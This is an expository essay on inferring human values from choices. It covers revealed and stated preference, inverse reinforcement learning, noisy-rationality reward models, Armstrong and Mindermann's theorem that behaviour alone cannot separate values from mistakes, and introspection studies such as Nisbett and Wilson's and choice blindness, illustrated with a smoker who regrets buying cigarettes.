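# Inferring human values from choices when people misjudge their own motives and emotions

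## Values, choices and the assumption that links them

Value learning is the problem of inferring what people care about from what they choose, what they say about themselves, and how they appear to feel. Economists have argued over the link between choice and preference since at least the 1930s. AI researchers later took up the problem because a system that acts on people's behalf needs some account of what they want, and accounts that engineers write by hand tend to leave things out. The evidence can mislead, because people act against their own values, misjudge why they did so, and misread feelings, including their own.

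Suppose a woman decides on Sunday to quit smoking. On Monday she buys a packet of cigarettes, and that evening she says she wishes she hadn't. Her purchase suggests that she values smoking more than quitting, but what she says on both days suggests the opposite. Her feelings are conflicting evidence too, since she feels relief at the first cigarette and regret within a few hours. Her remark that evening is only a report of regret, and she may make it because it is true or because the friend across the table disapproves of smoking.

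She has plenty of company. VanFrank, Malarcher and colleagues, in *Adult Smoking Cessation*, analysed a 2022 survey representing the 28.8 million American adults who smoked. About 68% wanted to quit and 53% had tried within the year, but only 8.8% had recently managed it. Someone who looked only at behaviour would conclude that the great majority prefer smoking, and someone who looked only at the answers would conclude that two thirds would rather stop. Regret is just as common. When Nayak, Pechacek and colleagues (2017), in *Regretting Ever Starting to Smoke*, asked 1,331 current smokers whether they would start again if they had it to do over, 71.5% answered no and only about 8% answered yes. Earlier American surveys had found 85% and 91%, and Nayak and colleagues suspect that some of the difference comes from the answer scale and from asking online instead of by telephone. So the statements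 are soft evidence too. (The question was also about ever having started, which is a different thing from regretting Monday's packet.)

### Terms for what people want and what they do

A person's values are what she cares about, as distinct from what she chooses. In reinforcement learning, which trains machine learning systems by reward, "value" also means an estimate of future reward. Nathan Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that papers often use both senses without distinguishing them. A reward function represents a person's values mathematically by assigning a number to each action in each situation, with higher numbers for actions that serve her better. Her policy describes what she would do in every situation, including when she is at a shop counter with a craving.

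The AI alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong uses the term "planner" for whatever turns a person's values into behaviour, including every bias and mistake. In his *Normative assumptions: regret* (2017), a planner p takes a reward function R and produces the policy p(R). Other people see only parts of the policy. A smoker who wants to stop but gives in to cravings can behave exactly like a smoker who loves cigarettes, plans perfectly and likes to sound repentant, and Armstrong has shown that no one can tell them apart from behaviour alone.

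Economists call a preference inferred from someone's choices a revealed preference, and one that the person reports in words a stated preference. Stafford, in *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice*, imagines a man who talks at length about his taste in music while his streaming account shows 847 hours of Taylor Swift in the past year. Revealed preference has high status in economics because it relies on what people do rather than what they say. The economist Paul Samuelson took the idea furthest. In 1938, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), he proposed to define preference in terms of choice and drop mental states altogether. On that definition, the smoker poses no puzzle, because buying the cigarettes means that she prefers them.

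Most economists did not follow him that far. In *How are preferences revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) distinguish revealed preferences, the tastes that would explain what someone did, from normative preferences, the person's actual interests. They accept that treating the two as identical is sometimes sensible, but list five circumstances in which they are more likely to differ: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, third-party marketing, and choices that trade the present against the future. The choice to smoke involves at least the last two.

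Stated preferences also have a weakness, because they depend on introspection, a person's direct access to her own mental states and to the causes of her choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) describes it as a way of learning about one's own mind that is generally thought to be unavailable to anyone else, and notes that no simple definition of it is widely accepted.

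### Working back from behaviour to a reward function

Inverse reinforcement learning starts with behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that scores well on it. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave three algorithms that assume the observed behaviour is optimal. Even under that assumption, a large set of reward functions fits any given behaviour. If the reward is zero for everything, for instance, chain-smoking and abstinence are equally optimal. As a rule of thumb, they suggested picking a reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by as much as possible. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) places the method close to revealed preference,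 extended from single decisions to long sequences of them. Work since 2000 has relaxed the assumption from optimal to approximately optimal behaviour, but has not dropped it. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, call it a big limitation when the person is still learning how to get what she wants, and they work out when an observer can recover the reward function of someone who starts badly and improves.

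Training from human feedback is easier for people because they don't have to demonstrate anything. In the experiments in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and marked which clip was better. Each answer is a preference label, a record that a person judged one of two options better. A neural network, the reward model, learns from the labels to give higher scores to the clips that people picked. A reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the agent to earn high scores, and the contractors compare clips of its new behaviour. A typical comparison took three to five seconds, and about an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Developers of language models use the same method, but with two written answers to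 a prompt instead of two clips.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) shows that both methods can be described as a person picking from a set of options, where the pick approximately maximises reward. In a comparison the options are the two clips on the screen, and in a demonstration they are everything the person could have done. Switching a robot off also counts, as a choice of "off" over letting the robot carry on. In most of these cases nobody has listed the options, so the researcher has to guess them. If an analyst assumes that the smoker could have walked out of the shop and had a pleasant evening, when her real alternative was an evening of withdrawal, the inferred reward function will be wrong whether or not she made a mistake.

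### The noisy-rationality formula

What remains is a rule for how choices depend on values in people who sometimes slip. The standard rule is noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality. It makes the probability of an option proportional to exp(β × its value), where "value" means the number that the reward function gives the option and exp is the exponential function:

P(option) = exp(β × value of the option) ÷ the sum of exp(β × value) over all the options

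With only two options, A and B, this reduces to

P(A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β × (value of A − value of B)))

With β set to 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952 and which most reward models use today. It works like the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other. Because only the gap matters, adding the same constant to every score changes none of the probabilities, as Lambert notes.

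Suppose A is worth 4, B is worth 3, and β = 1. The gap is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1 ÷ (1 + 0.37) is about 0.73, so the person picks A about 73% of the time. With the same gap, this rises to about 88% when β = 2 and more than 99% when β = 5.

A learning system uses Bayes's rule to run the formula backwards, from choice to value. Jern's textbook chapter *Social cognition* gives an example. Jules can have either a peach or a set of three fruits (an apple, an orange and a banana), and she takes the peach. If every fruit were worth 1 to her, she would do this only 12% of the time. If a peach were worth 4 and the others 1 each, she would do it 73% of the time. An observer who began with even odds between those two hypotheses should now put about 86% on Jules being a peach-lover. Rue takes a peach, an apple and an orange over a single banana. She would do this 88% of the time if she valued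 every fruit equally and 99% of the time if she were a peach-lover, so an observer who began with even odds should put only about 53% on her being one. Choices that require a sacrifice are much more informative than choices that anybody would have made.

The parameter β measures how reliably a person's choices follow her values. At zero she chooses at random, and as β grows towards infinity the probability that she takes the best option approaches one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes β as the labeller's precision. Jeon and colleagues make it less arbitrary with a derivation that starts from a person's average shortfall, which is how much worse her choices do on average than the best available ones. (In the example above it is 0.27, since 27% of the choices each lose one unit.) If the shortfall is all one knows about her, the formula gives the pattern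 of choice that assumes the least beyond it, and a larger shortfall means a lower β.

Choices alone don't determine β, however, because only β multiplied by the gap enters the formula. Someone with strong preferences and a low β can make the same choices as someone with weak preferences and a high β. According to the *Survey*, researchers need a calibration task with a known reward function to estimate β. They usually pick one value and keep it fixed. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still describes this as the standard approach, and proposes varying β from judgement to judgement according to how reliable each one is likely to be.

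Using the formula with a fixed β assumes that people are always more likely to choose the better option, and that mistakes become vanishingly rare as the gap in value grows. It also assumes that only the options' values affect the choice, so packaging, cravings and the time of day make no difference, and a mistake one day doesn't affect the chance of one the next. Christiano and colleagues found part of this too optimistic. They added an assumption that people answer at random 10% of the time, because raters make some errors however obvious the comparison. That lowers the 73% to 71% and caps the probability of choosing the better option at 95%.

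Their correction does not solve the problem of the smoker. Suppose she buys cigarettes on nine days out of ten. With β = 1, the formula implies that cigarettes are worth about 2.2 units more to her than going without, and another year of purchases at the same rate would only increase confidence in that estimate. The formula would also predict her next purchase fairly well. But a model can predict what someone does and still be wrong about what she values, a concern that Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) illustrated with such a smoker in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. The formula allows for random errors, which are independent of one another and of the thing judged, and so average out over many choices. Her errors, if they are errors, are systematic. They lean the same way every day, so averaging does not remove them.

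Lambert still considers the two-option version of the formula a useful approximation that often works well in training language models, and addiction rarely affects how people compare two answers to a prompt. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) says noisy rationality has several attractive properties but concludes that inferring values accurately will take richer models of how people fall short of rationality.

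### Better than chance at what?

If the smoker's purchases give a misleading picture of her values, her regret might help to correct it, provided that a system can recognise that regret. In *Normative assumptions: answers, emotions, and narratives* (2017), Armstrong proposed training a system to recognise the most important human emotions and then using them to interpret what people say. He wrote that the recognition need not be perfect, since "humans are not perfect at it either, but are better than chance".

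That is plausible, but "better than chance" means little without a specified task, and the smoker's case involves three separate abilities. One is reading other people, as when her friend hears the remark on Monday evening and has to judge whether it expresses regret or politeness. Armstrong's sentence is about this ability, and better than chance is a low standard for it. A judge who picks from six emotions at random is right one time in six, so a judge who is right 40% of the time does far better than chance but is still wrong more often than not.

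People can also misread their own feelings. The smoker takes her bad mood for regret, but it could be tiredness or the start of withdrawal. Her friend can't observe her feelings directly to check. It isn't obvious how much she observes them directly herself, since people can also learn about their own minds the way they learn about other people's, by noticing their expression in a mirror or remembering how they have behaved before.

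Knowing her motives means knowing why she bought the packet. She might blame a stressful day when the main cause was the display behind the till. The psychologists Nisbett and Wilson argued that people who explain their own responses do not observe the causes at all. They answer from an implicit common-sense theory of what usually causes what, according to the summary in *Introspection, psychology of* (Von Eckhardt, 2017). If that is right, a stranger who shares the theory could explain Monday's purchase about as well as she can. Chance accuracy is also much harder to define for this task, because she has no list of possible causes to pick from. She could easily be right that she feels regret and wrong about why she bought the cigarettes, so a system that gave both reports the same weight would rely too much on one of them.

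## Why choices alone cannot separate values from mistakes

What the smoker says about herself is unreliable, and even a complete record of her behaviour would not show which choices reflect her values and which are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They imagine an observer who knows her whole policy, including what she would do in situations that never come up. This observer can predict her perfectly, yet every possible account of her values still fits what he knows.

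Ng and Russell found a milder ambiguity, in which different reward functions fit the same optimal behaviour. Some of these functions differ only by a constant or a positive factor, which is harmless because they rank actions the same way. Others rank actions differently, but an observer can tell them apart by seeing optimal behaviour in enough environments. If the person may be making mistakes, seeing more environments may not help.

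### Every reward function fits every policy

In the formal version, a person moves through states and takes one action in each. Her reward function R takes values between −1 and 1, and her policy is π. If a planner p gives p(R) = π, the pair (p, R) is a decomposition of the policy, and no observation of her behaviour can count against it.

The first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. The proof, which Armstrong and Mindermann call trivial, is to let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function. Suppose the smoker cares only about owning as many umbrellas as possible, but her planner makes her buy cigarettes on Monday whatever she cares about. This explains the purchase as completely as a love of smoking does.

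The fruit example in the previous section seems to escape the problem, since an observer who saw Jules take a single peach could conclude that she probably loved peaches. But that calculation assumed noisy rationality with β = 1, which is a planner. An observer who doesn't know the planner has to average over all the candidates:

P(π given R) = the sum, over all planners p, of P(π given R and p) × P(p)

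Here P(p) is the probability he gave planner p before he saw any behaviour. Without it, he cannot use Bayes's rule to calculate the left-hand side. Armstrong and Mindermann treat this as an instance of David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra assumption.

None of this would matter much if a system could find a cautious policy that did tolerably well whatever the smoker valued. No such policy exists in general. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a bound that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for corrupted reward signals. For every policy π that the system might follow,

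max over R of shortfall(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of shortfall(π′, R)

So for any policy, some reward function makes its shortfall at least half the largest possible. In a single choice between buying cigarettes and leaving the shop, the largest possible shortfall is 2, when the system picks an option worth −1 and the other was worth 1. A system that always buys for her could fall short by that much, and so could one that always refuses. Tossing a coin cuts the worst case in half, to 1, and no policy does better. This worst case covers every possible reward function, including many that no human has had, so it is a poor guide to how badly a real system would do. But it shows that caution gives little protection to a system that has only behaviour to learn from.

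### Three absurd decompositions

Some decompositions reproduce a policy exactly but give an absurd account of the person. Armstrong and Mindermann call these decompositions degenerate and construct three of them from the policy alone.

The indifferent pair combines the planner from the proof above, which returns π for any reward function, with a reward function that is zero everywhere. On this account, the smoker wants nothing but still acts as she does.

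In the greedy pair, the planner picks whichever action has the highest immediate reward, and the reward function gives 1 to the action that π specifies in each state and 0 to every other action. The planner therefore always picks the action that π specifies, and on this account she wants to do exactly what she does.

The double-negative pair negates both the planner and the reward function of the greedy pair. Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative of a planner by −p(R) = p(−R), so the negative of the greedy planner always picks the action with the lowest reward. The negated reward function gives −1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else. The two negations cancel, so this pair produces the same policy as the greedy pair.

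On the smoker's single choice at the counter, the three compare with an ordinary reading as follows. (The numbers in the last row are only an illustration.)

| Decomposition | Reward for buying | Reward for leaving | Why she buys | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | She would buy whatever she wanted | 0 |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | She picks the best option | 0 |
| Double-negative | −1 | 0 | She picks the worst option | 1 |
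| What most people would say | 0 | 1 | She wants to leave but gives in to a craving | 1 |

The double-negative pair happens to agree with common sense about Monday's purchase, but it implies that she is equally wrong about everything else she does, including eating lunch and taking her hand off a hot stove. The indifferent and greedy pairs imply that she has never made a mistake. Only the ordinary reading has a shortfall that varies from one choice to the next, and anyone trying to help her would need to know how it varies.

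### Why preferring simple explanations does not help

Scientists constantly face more theories than their data can distinguish, and they deal with this partly through Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple theories. A planner that makes an umbrella enthusiast buy cigarettes looks contrived, so this principle should rule it out. In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, Armstrong recalls that he first thought simplicity might help.

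He and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. Applying p to R yields the policy and takes very little extra code, so no decomposition (p, R) can be much simpler than the policy. The three degenerate pairs are close to this minimum, because each consists of the policy and a few generic instructions. If the shortest program for the smoker's policy were a billion bits long, a degenerate pair might need a few hundred bits more, and no other decomposition could need far fewer than a billion.

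The pair (p, R) that people would accept combines sensible values with familiar weaknesses. Adding the same minus signs gives (−p, −R), which fits the smoker's policy equally well and is about as simple. Under this second pair, she wants to be ill, poor and friendless. Buying cigarettes is one of her few choices that serve these goals, and she pursues them so badly that she usually ends up healthy, solvent and liked.

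Both results depend on the programming language, because a program's length depends on the language it is written in. One could design a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the sensible decomposition and every other decomposition takes millions of symbols. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their proofs to languages in which the operations they use, such as applying a planner or adding the minus signs, lengthen a description by at most a small number c. What counts as small is judged by intuition, and nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable in general. The requirement is mild, though, since in most programming languages the greedy planner is just a loop over the possible actions.

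The two pairs are only about equally simple, so a simplicity prior could still favor one of them. In a standard simplicity prior, each extra bit halves an explanation's weight, so if the minus signs added ten bits, the sensible pair would be about a thousand times more probable than its reversal. But the size of that advantage, and even which pair had it, would depend on the language chosen to describe them and have nothing to do with the smoker.

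Changing the measure of simplicity does not obviously help either. A measure that also counts running time might penalise the greedy pair, because its planner has to consult the policy once for every possible action. But Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the indifferent pair escapes this penalty, and that the other two do as well if planners may read the program that computes the reward function. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone, or of the reward function alone, fails because each degenerate pair already has one very simple half. Some people have suggested requiring the two halves to be about equally complex. That excludes all three pairs, but a pair that combines the indifferent pair in some situations with the greedy pair in the rest could still meet the requirement.

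They conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible decomposition is more complex than the degenerate ones, and their arguments are mostly qualitative. A sensible planner has to include the exact size of each bias. In one experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would need to get such details right for that person. Judgements of rationality also vary between cultures and individuals, and even the order of survey questions can change how people assess their own values. So a decomposition contains information about whoever made it as well as about the person it describes. Philosophers and economists have also looked for a simple rule that goes from behaviour to values for a very long time without finding one.

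These arguments show that the sensible decomposition is complex, but not that it is more complex than it needs to be. Her policy is complex too, and the shortest program for it might compute it from her actual values and weaknesses. In that case, the sensible decomposition would add almost no complexity. The best reason to doubt this is that the sensible pair determines how large a mistake each choice is in every situation, and nobody knows a short way to compute that from the policy, whereas the degenerate pairs give the same answer every time. Even if the conjecture is false, Occam's razor would still not single out the sensible pair, because the reversed pair would be about as simple.

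### Alice, Bob and the poker hand

Real people don't have planners that turn every goal into its opposite, but Xavier O'Rourke devised a more realistic example. Alice is playing poker against Bob, and in the paper's version she holds two kings. The five shared cards are a seven, two tens, a queen and another king, so she has a full house and loses only if Bob holds the other two tens. That is unlikely, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice could fold and let Bob have the money, but she calls, so the better hand will take it.

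Alice may have called because she wants the money and trusts the odds, in which case she expects to win. Or she may want Bob, think that a big win would put him in a good mood, and trust his confidence, in which case she expects to lose. She would have folded if she wanted the money but trusted his confidence, or wanted Bob but trusted the odds. Her call therefore rules out two of the four combinations of motive and belief, but leaves one for each motive. An observer cannot infer her motive from the call without already having a view about her beliefs.

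Choices in games also cannot separate values from mistakes on their own. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) infers preferences from choices in games with a partner. It notes that different assumptions about planning or the partner can change an action's value even when the preferences stay the same. It calculates each action's value by assuming that the player acts optimally in the remaining rounds.

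An observer could ask Alice what she wants, but as Armstrong points out in *Poker example*, people have strong reasons to lie about both sex and poker strategy. Watching her play other hands may not reveal what she wants either. If she mainly wants Bob, she may have played hard all evening because she thinks he will get more enjoyment from beating a worthy opponent.

The theorem concerns policies, however, and two programs that produce the same action can provide different evidence about what a person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann give two programs that Alice might be running. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50%. Both lead her to call in this hand, but most readers would conclude that Alice wants money if she is running the first program and wants Bob if she is running the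 second.

That conclusion depends on the labels, though. A programmer's label tells us which number is the chance of winning, but brain activity has no labels, so someone has to work out what each part of it represents. This is a version of the problem of how symbols get their meaning.

Even when anyone can read an agent's program, it may be unclear which of its actions reflect its values and which are mistakes. In his earlier piece on assigning values to humans, Armstrong describes an agent that keeps pressing button A until an outsider presses a third button, then keeps pressing B until the outsider presses it again, and then returns to A. Perhaps the agent wants to press A and the outsider is performing something like coercive brain surgery. Perhaps it wants to press B and the outsider is freeing it from tiresome social obligations. Or perhaps the outsider changes which button it enjoys.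 One reader suggested checking whether the intervention harms the agent's evolutionary fitness to settle this. But that assumes something about the agent's goals, and Armstrong and Mindermann reject the corresponding assumption for people, whose goals they say are certainly not the same as evolution's.

### People do it all the time

People seem to infer each other's values from behaviour. The smoker's friend has known her for years, has a fair idea of what she cares about, and is often right about what she will do next. Armstrong takes up this objection in *Is my result wrong?*, where he admits that he found the theorem counterintuitive himself. People often agree with others' estimates of their values, and those estimates predict what they do.

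Armstrong replies that people have the missing assumptions built in. Roughly, each person has an "empathy module" that estimates what someone wants from how she behaves, and a prediction module that uses this estimate to predict what she will do. Both evolved, and they differ little from person to person. So two people who watch the smoker reach similar conclusions about what she wants, and so does the smoker herself, who also has access to her own deliberations. Armstrong therefore considers both the theorem and the objection correct, because values can be inferred from behaviour combined with these shared assumptions, but not from behaviour alone.

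This also weakens the evidence in the objection. When the smoker agrees that her friend has understood her, she is using much the same module as her friend, so her agreement is only partly independent confirmation. Successful prediction is better evidence that the friend has understood something, though not necessarily the smoker's values. The reply works as long as people share the assumptions, whether or not the brain contains a distinct module for them.

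Armstrong expects the modules to fail in unfamiliar situations, such as when people can modify themselves at will, or when the being is an AI system or a merger of human and machine. The modules also differ somewhat between cultures. A 1984 study by Joan Miller found that Americans tended to explain behaviour by the person's character, while Indians gave more weight to circumstances. Armstrong thinks the future of *Star Trek* is more typical, in the relevant sense, than seventh-century China, because its aliens are slightly exaggerated modern people.

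Armstrong gives the example of programmers building a clickbait detector. They collect examples, train a neural network on them, and adjust it until the results look right. But an article is clickbait if people are likely to click on it and would not really want to read it, and the programmers use their own empathy modules to decide which articles qualify. This feels like debugging, and Armstrong doesn't object to it in itself, since other people would mostly make the same judgements. But he expects the detector to generalise badly to new kinds of material, and sometimes to people unlike the programmers.

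### How much would one weak assumption do?

A commenter on *Is my result wrong?* thought the theorem treats values as a property with no specified connection to anything observable, and that the same reasoning would show that computers have no files. Someone who simulated a computer atom by atom would never need the concept of a file, and could not find one in the simulation without first defining it. "What you see when you click on the file viewer" would be a rough but usable definition. The commenter proposed an equally rough assumption for values, that what people do serves their values better than most of what they could have done.

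This assumption is much weaker than noisy rationality, but it still excludes the double-negative pair, under which every action is the worst available. It also excludes the indifferent pair, because no action can be better than most when all of them are worth nothing. If people's ordinary choices are mostly good ones, it excludes the reversal of the sensible pair too. In the discussion of Armstrong's earlier piece, another commenter described going into the kitchen, picking up a knife and making a sandwich. We can reject a reward function under which a stabbing would have been preferable.

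Assuming that people do better than random does not rule out the greedy pair, however, because under it every action is perfect. To rule it out, one also has to require a simple reward function, since the greedy pair's reward function is as complicated as the policy itself. A commenter who proposed roughly this combination noticed that it tends to mistake simple side effects of people's actions, such as increasing entropy, for their goal. Another raised the possibility that human activity might be making a terrible future more likely than random behaviour would. A system that assumed people do better than random would then have to conclude that they wanted that future.

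Armstrong agreed that a few such constraints remove all the decompositions he had named, but said that many others simpler than the sensible one would remain. He thought removing those would take more and more information, until the programmers had in effect written the sensible reward function by hand. His opponent thought a few constraints might remove most of the harmful candidates, which could be good enough. Neither offered a way to measure how many would be left, so they did not settle the disagreement.

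The weak assumption is not enough in the smoker's case. It implies that most of what she does is good for her by her own standards, which nobody doubted, but we can't tell from it whether Monday's purchase is one of the exceptions. Whether buying cigarettes was a good decision also depends on what else she could have done, which the commenter admitted still needed a definition.

Stronger assumptions give stronger conclusions but are less likely to be true of people. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show this for someone who is still learning. If the observer assumes only that her average shortfall shrinks towards zero over time, he can infer her preferred action in each state but nothing general about how she ranks the other actions. If he assumes noisy rationality, he can bound the error in his estimate of her whole reward function, and the bound depends on how often she visited each state. They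 point out that a perfectly noisy-rational person would know the exact value of every action and make mistakes only when choosing, which is not how people with limited time and knowledge behave.

### Assumptions that help define values

Noisy rationality and the weak assumption are both what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. These are assumptions about the reward function, the planner or both that favour some decompositions over others and that nobody can deduce from observation. Treating regret as a sign that a choice was a mistake would be another normative assumption. The theorem applies to human observers as well as machines, so if people broadly agree about each other's values, they must already share some normative assumptions.

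Armstrong's optimism rests on that agreement. *Figuring out what Alice wants* grants that in real life one could usually tell an Alice who loves money from one who loves Bob by seeing how she responds to his flirting or what she tells her closest friends. But an Alice who wants Bob could also behave, in every situation, exactly like one who wants money. People dismiss this possibility because such an Alice doesn't fit their idea of a human being. Armstrong therefore describes value learning as "impossible in theory, but doable in practice". Researchers would only need to extract the assumptions people already use to interpret each other, rather than derive the right ones from first principles. Learning those assumptions would help with inferring everyone's values, whereas learning one person's values reveals nobody else's.

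He goes further and holds that these assumptions form part of a definition of human values. *Learning values, or defining them?* explains the difference between learning and defining with two questions. The first is whether there is a teapot somewhere between the orbits of Earth and Mars. Nobody has searched all of that space, but there either is a teapot or there isn't. The second is who won the 1986 World Cup match between England and Argentina, in which Diego Maradona scored with his hand and the referee allowed the goal. Everyone already knows all the relevant facts, so further investigation wouldn't help. Whether Argentina won depends on whether "winning" means the official result or a result within the rules.

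Armstrong thinks values are more like the match, in that a procedure defines them. Researchers usually write as if values were like the teapot, with a true reward function that a procedure estimates imperfectly. The difference matters when the procedure has a flaw. Someone who believes in a true reward function will try to make the procedure converge better, although nobody has defined what it should converge to. Those who regard the procedure as a definition will ask whether it is a good one. For instance, defining victory by the official result lets a team win by cheating out of the referee's sight, and one can ask whether that is acceptable for the purpose at hand.

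The theorem alone does not establish this view. It shows that behaviour can't settle what the smoker values, but there could still be a fact about it in her brain, just as there may be a fact about which program Alice is running. Armstrong's case also depends on the lack of a satisfactory definition of a true reward function, and he argues that even people who believe in one would do better to focus on the procedure.

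A commenter on *Figuring out what Alice wants* objected that the assumptions people use are as hard to identify as their values, since both have to be inferred from what people do. Armstrong agreed that extracting the assumptions is no easier, but didn't think the problem was insoluble. He proposed looking inside the brain for the small models people form of situations and the labels of "better" and "worse" they attach to the possibilities. The commenter replied that this needs further assumptions about which models and labels are a person's own. While the friend is imagining how the smoker feels, her brain presumably contains a rough copy of the smoker's preferences, which a system shouldn't mistake for her own. Armstrong conceded that reading such things from a brain is still mostly science fiction. The commenter still thought it seemed the most promising approach to value learning.

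The commenter also worried that people's present judgements of each other could be wrong. If the friend thinks the smoker doesn't really want to quit, but would change her mind on reflection, then a system that copied the friend's way of judging would copy the mistake. Armstrong asked what it would mean for the smoker to "actually" have the other values. The commenter could offer only what he called a pseudo-definition: the values the friend would attribute to the smoker after a lot of time to reflect and with more information.

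## How accurately people report the reasons for their choices

Behaviour alone cannot show whether Monday's purchase was a mistake, so the next step is to ask the smoker why she made it. How far we can trust her answer depends on how well people know the causes of their own choices. Experiments suggest that they know a good deal about some kinds of choice and very little about others. This work followed a very influential sceptical view that people do not observe the causes of their choices at all.

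### Four identical pairs of stockings

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) described a study in which they posed as consumer researchers, laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When the interviewers asked why, nobody mentioned position, and virtually everyone denied that it could have had an effect when asked about it directly.

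In their other studies, people overlooked real influences and reported ones that had no detectable effect. Students who had memorised the word pair "ocean–moon" were more likely to answer "Tide" when they later had to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, memorising the pairs raised the rate of the expected answer from 10% to 20%, but the students almost never gave the pairs as a reason. They said Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. Other students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Leaving out a description of the baby's messy crib made no detectable difference to how moving readers found the scene, yet 86% of those who had read the description said it added to the effect.

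Nisbett and Wilson took these errors as evidence that people explain their choices using common-sense theories. People cite a stocking's weave rather than its position on the table because only the weave seems a plausible reason for liking it. On this account, people can still be right, since plausible causes are often the real ones, but an outsider should be able to guess their reasons just as accurately.

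Nisbett tested this prediction with Nancy Bellows. Women read a job applicant's file and rated how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she seemed. The researchers varied five details between readers, such as whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, so they could calculate how much each detail really changed the ratings. For intelligence, the readers' accounts of what had swayed them had a correlation of 0.94 with the real effects, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation. But observers who had never seen the file, and knew only a brief summary of each detail, reached 0.98. For the other three ratings the readers' accounts were close to worthless, with correlations between −0.31 and 0.14, and the observers did about equally badly. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed that a correct report should count as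 evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's. (Critics later reanalysed the applicant study, objected to its statistical tests and found clear evidence that the readers did have some access to their reasons.)

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged limits in their studies. They had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although they were no better than their subjects at predicting which details would matter. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. In several studies, the hidden influence may have mattered less than the reasons people gave, in which case they were not really mistaken.

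The four-to-one ratio in the stocking study describes the shoppers as a group, and nobody can say which of them would have chosen differently if the pairs had been in another order. A shopper could observe what she noticed and felt as she compared the stockings, but not a pattern in 52 people's choices. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes the related objection that sceptical readings of the study are mistaken about what introspection is supposed to observe.

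### Swapping the photographs

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to catch people giving reasons that could not be true. They showed 120 participants pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter slid the chosen photograph across the table and asked participants why they had chosen it. In three of the fifteen trials, he used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

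Johansson and colleagues used the term "choice blindness" for people's failure to notice that someone has swapped the option they chose for the one they rejected. When people chose between two faces, they noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Counting every later sign of suspicion raised the total to no more than 26%. People were no better at detecting swaps when the two faces looked quite different.

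Most people did not notice the swap and explained a choice they had not made. Independent raters found these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real choices. Some explanations mentioned features that only the rejected face had. Others fitted the original choice, as when someone praised the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the photograph on the table. Of the people who had noticed nothing, 84% believed they would have noticed such a swap.

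Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) connected this work to Nisbett and Wilson's article in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*. They thought the article was perhaps the most cited in recent research on consciousness, but that no experimental programme was continuing it. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* reports that other researchers have since found choice blindness in consumer preferences, moral decisions and reports of symptoms.

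Accepting the wrong photograph doesn't show that people invent their reasons for ordinary choices too, because someone who accepts it could still have known her reasons when she chose. She may have forgotten which face she picked, noticed the swap and said nothing, or cared so little that she was happy to change her mind. (People can even come to prefer the option they rejected, as Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) note in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*.)

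Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, tried helping people to remember their choices. They repeated the experiment with 30 students, but after one of the swapped choices the interviewer returned the photograph face down and questioned the student for 17 to 45 minutes. She asked the student to go back to the moment when the pictures appeared and describe what they had looked at first, how, and what happened next, but she never asked why they had chosen the face. The student turned the photograph over only after the interview. Students detected the swap in 20 of 25 such trials (80%), compared with 16 of 48 (33%) when they only had to give their reasons in the usual way.

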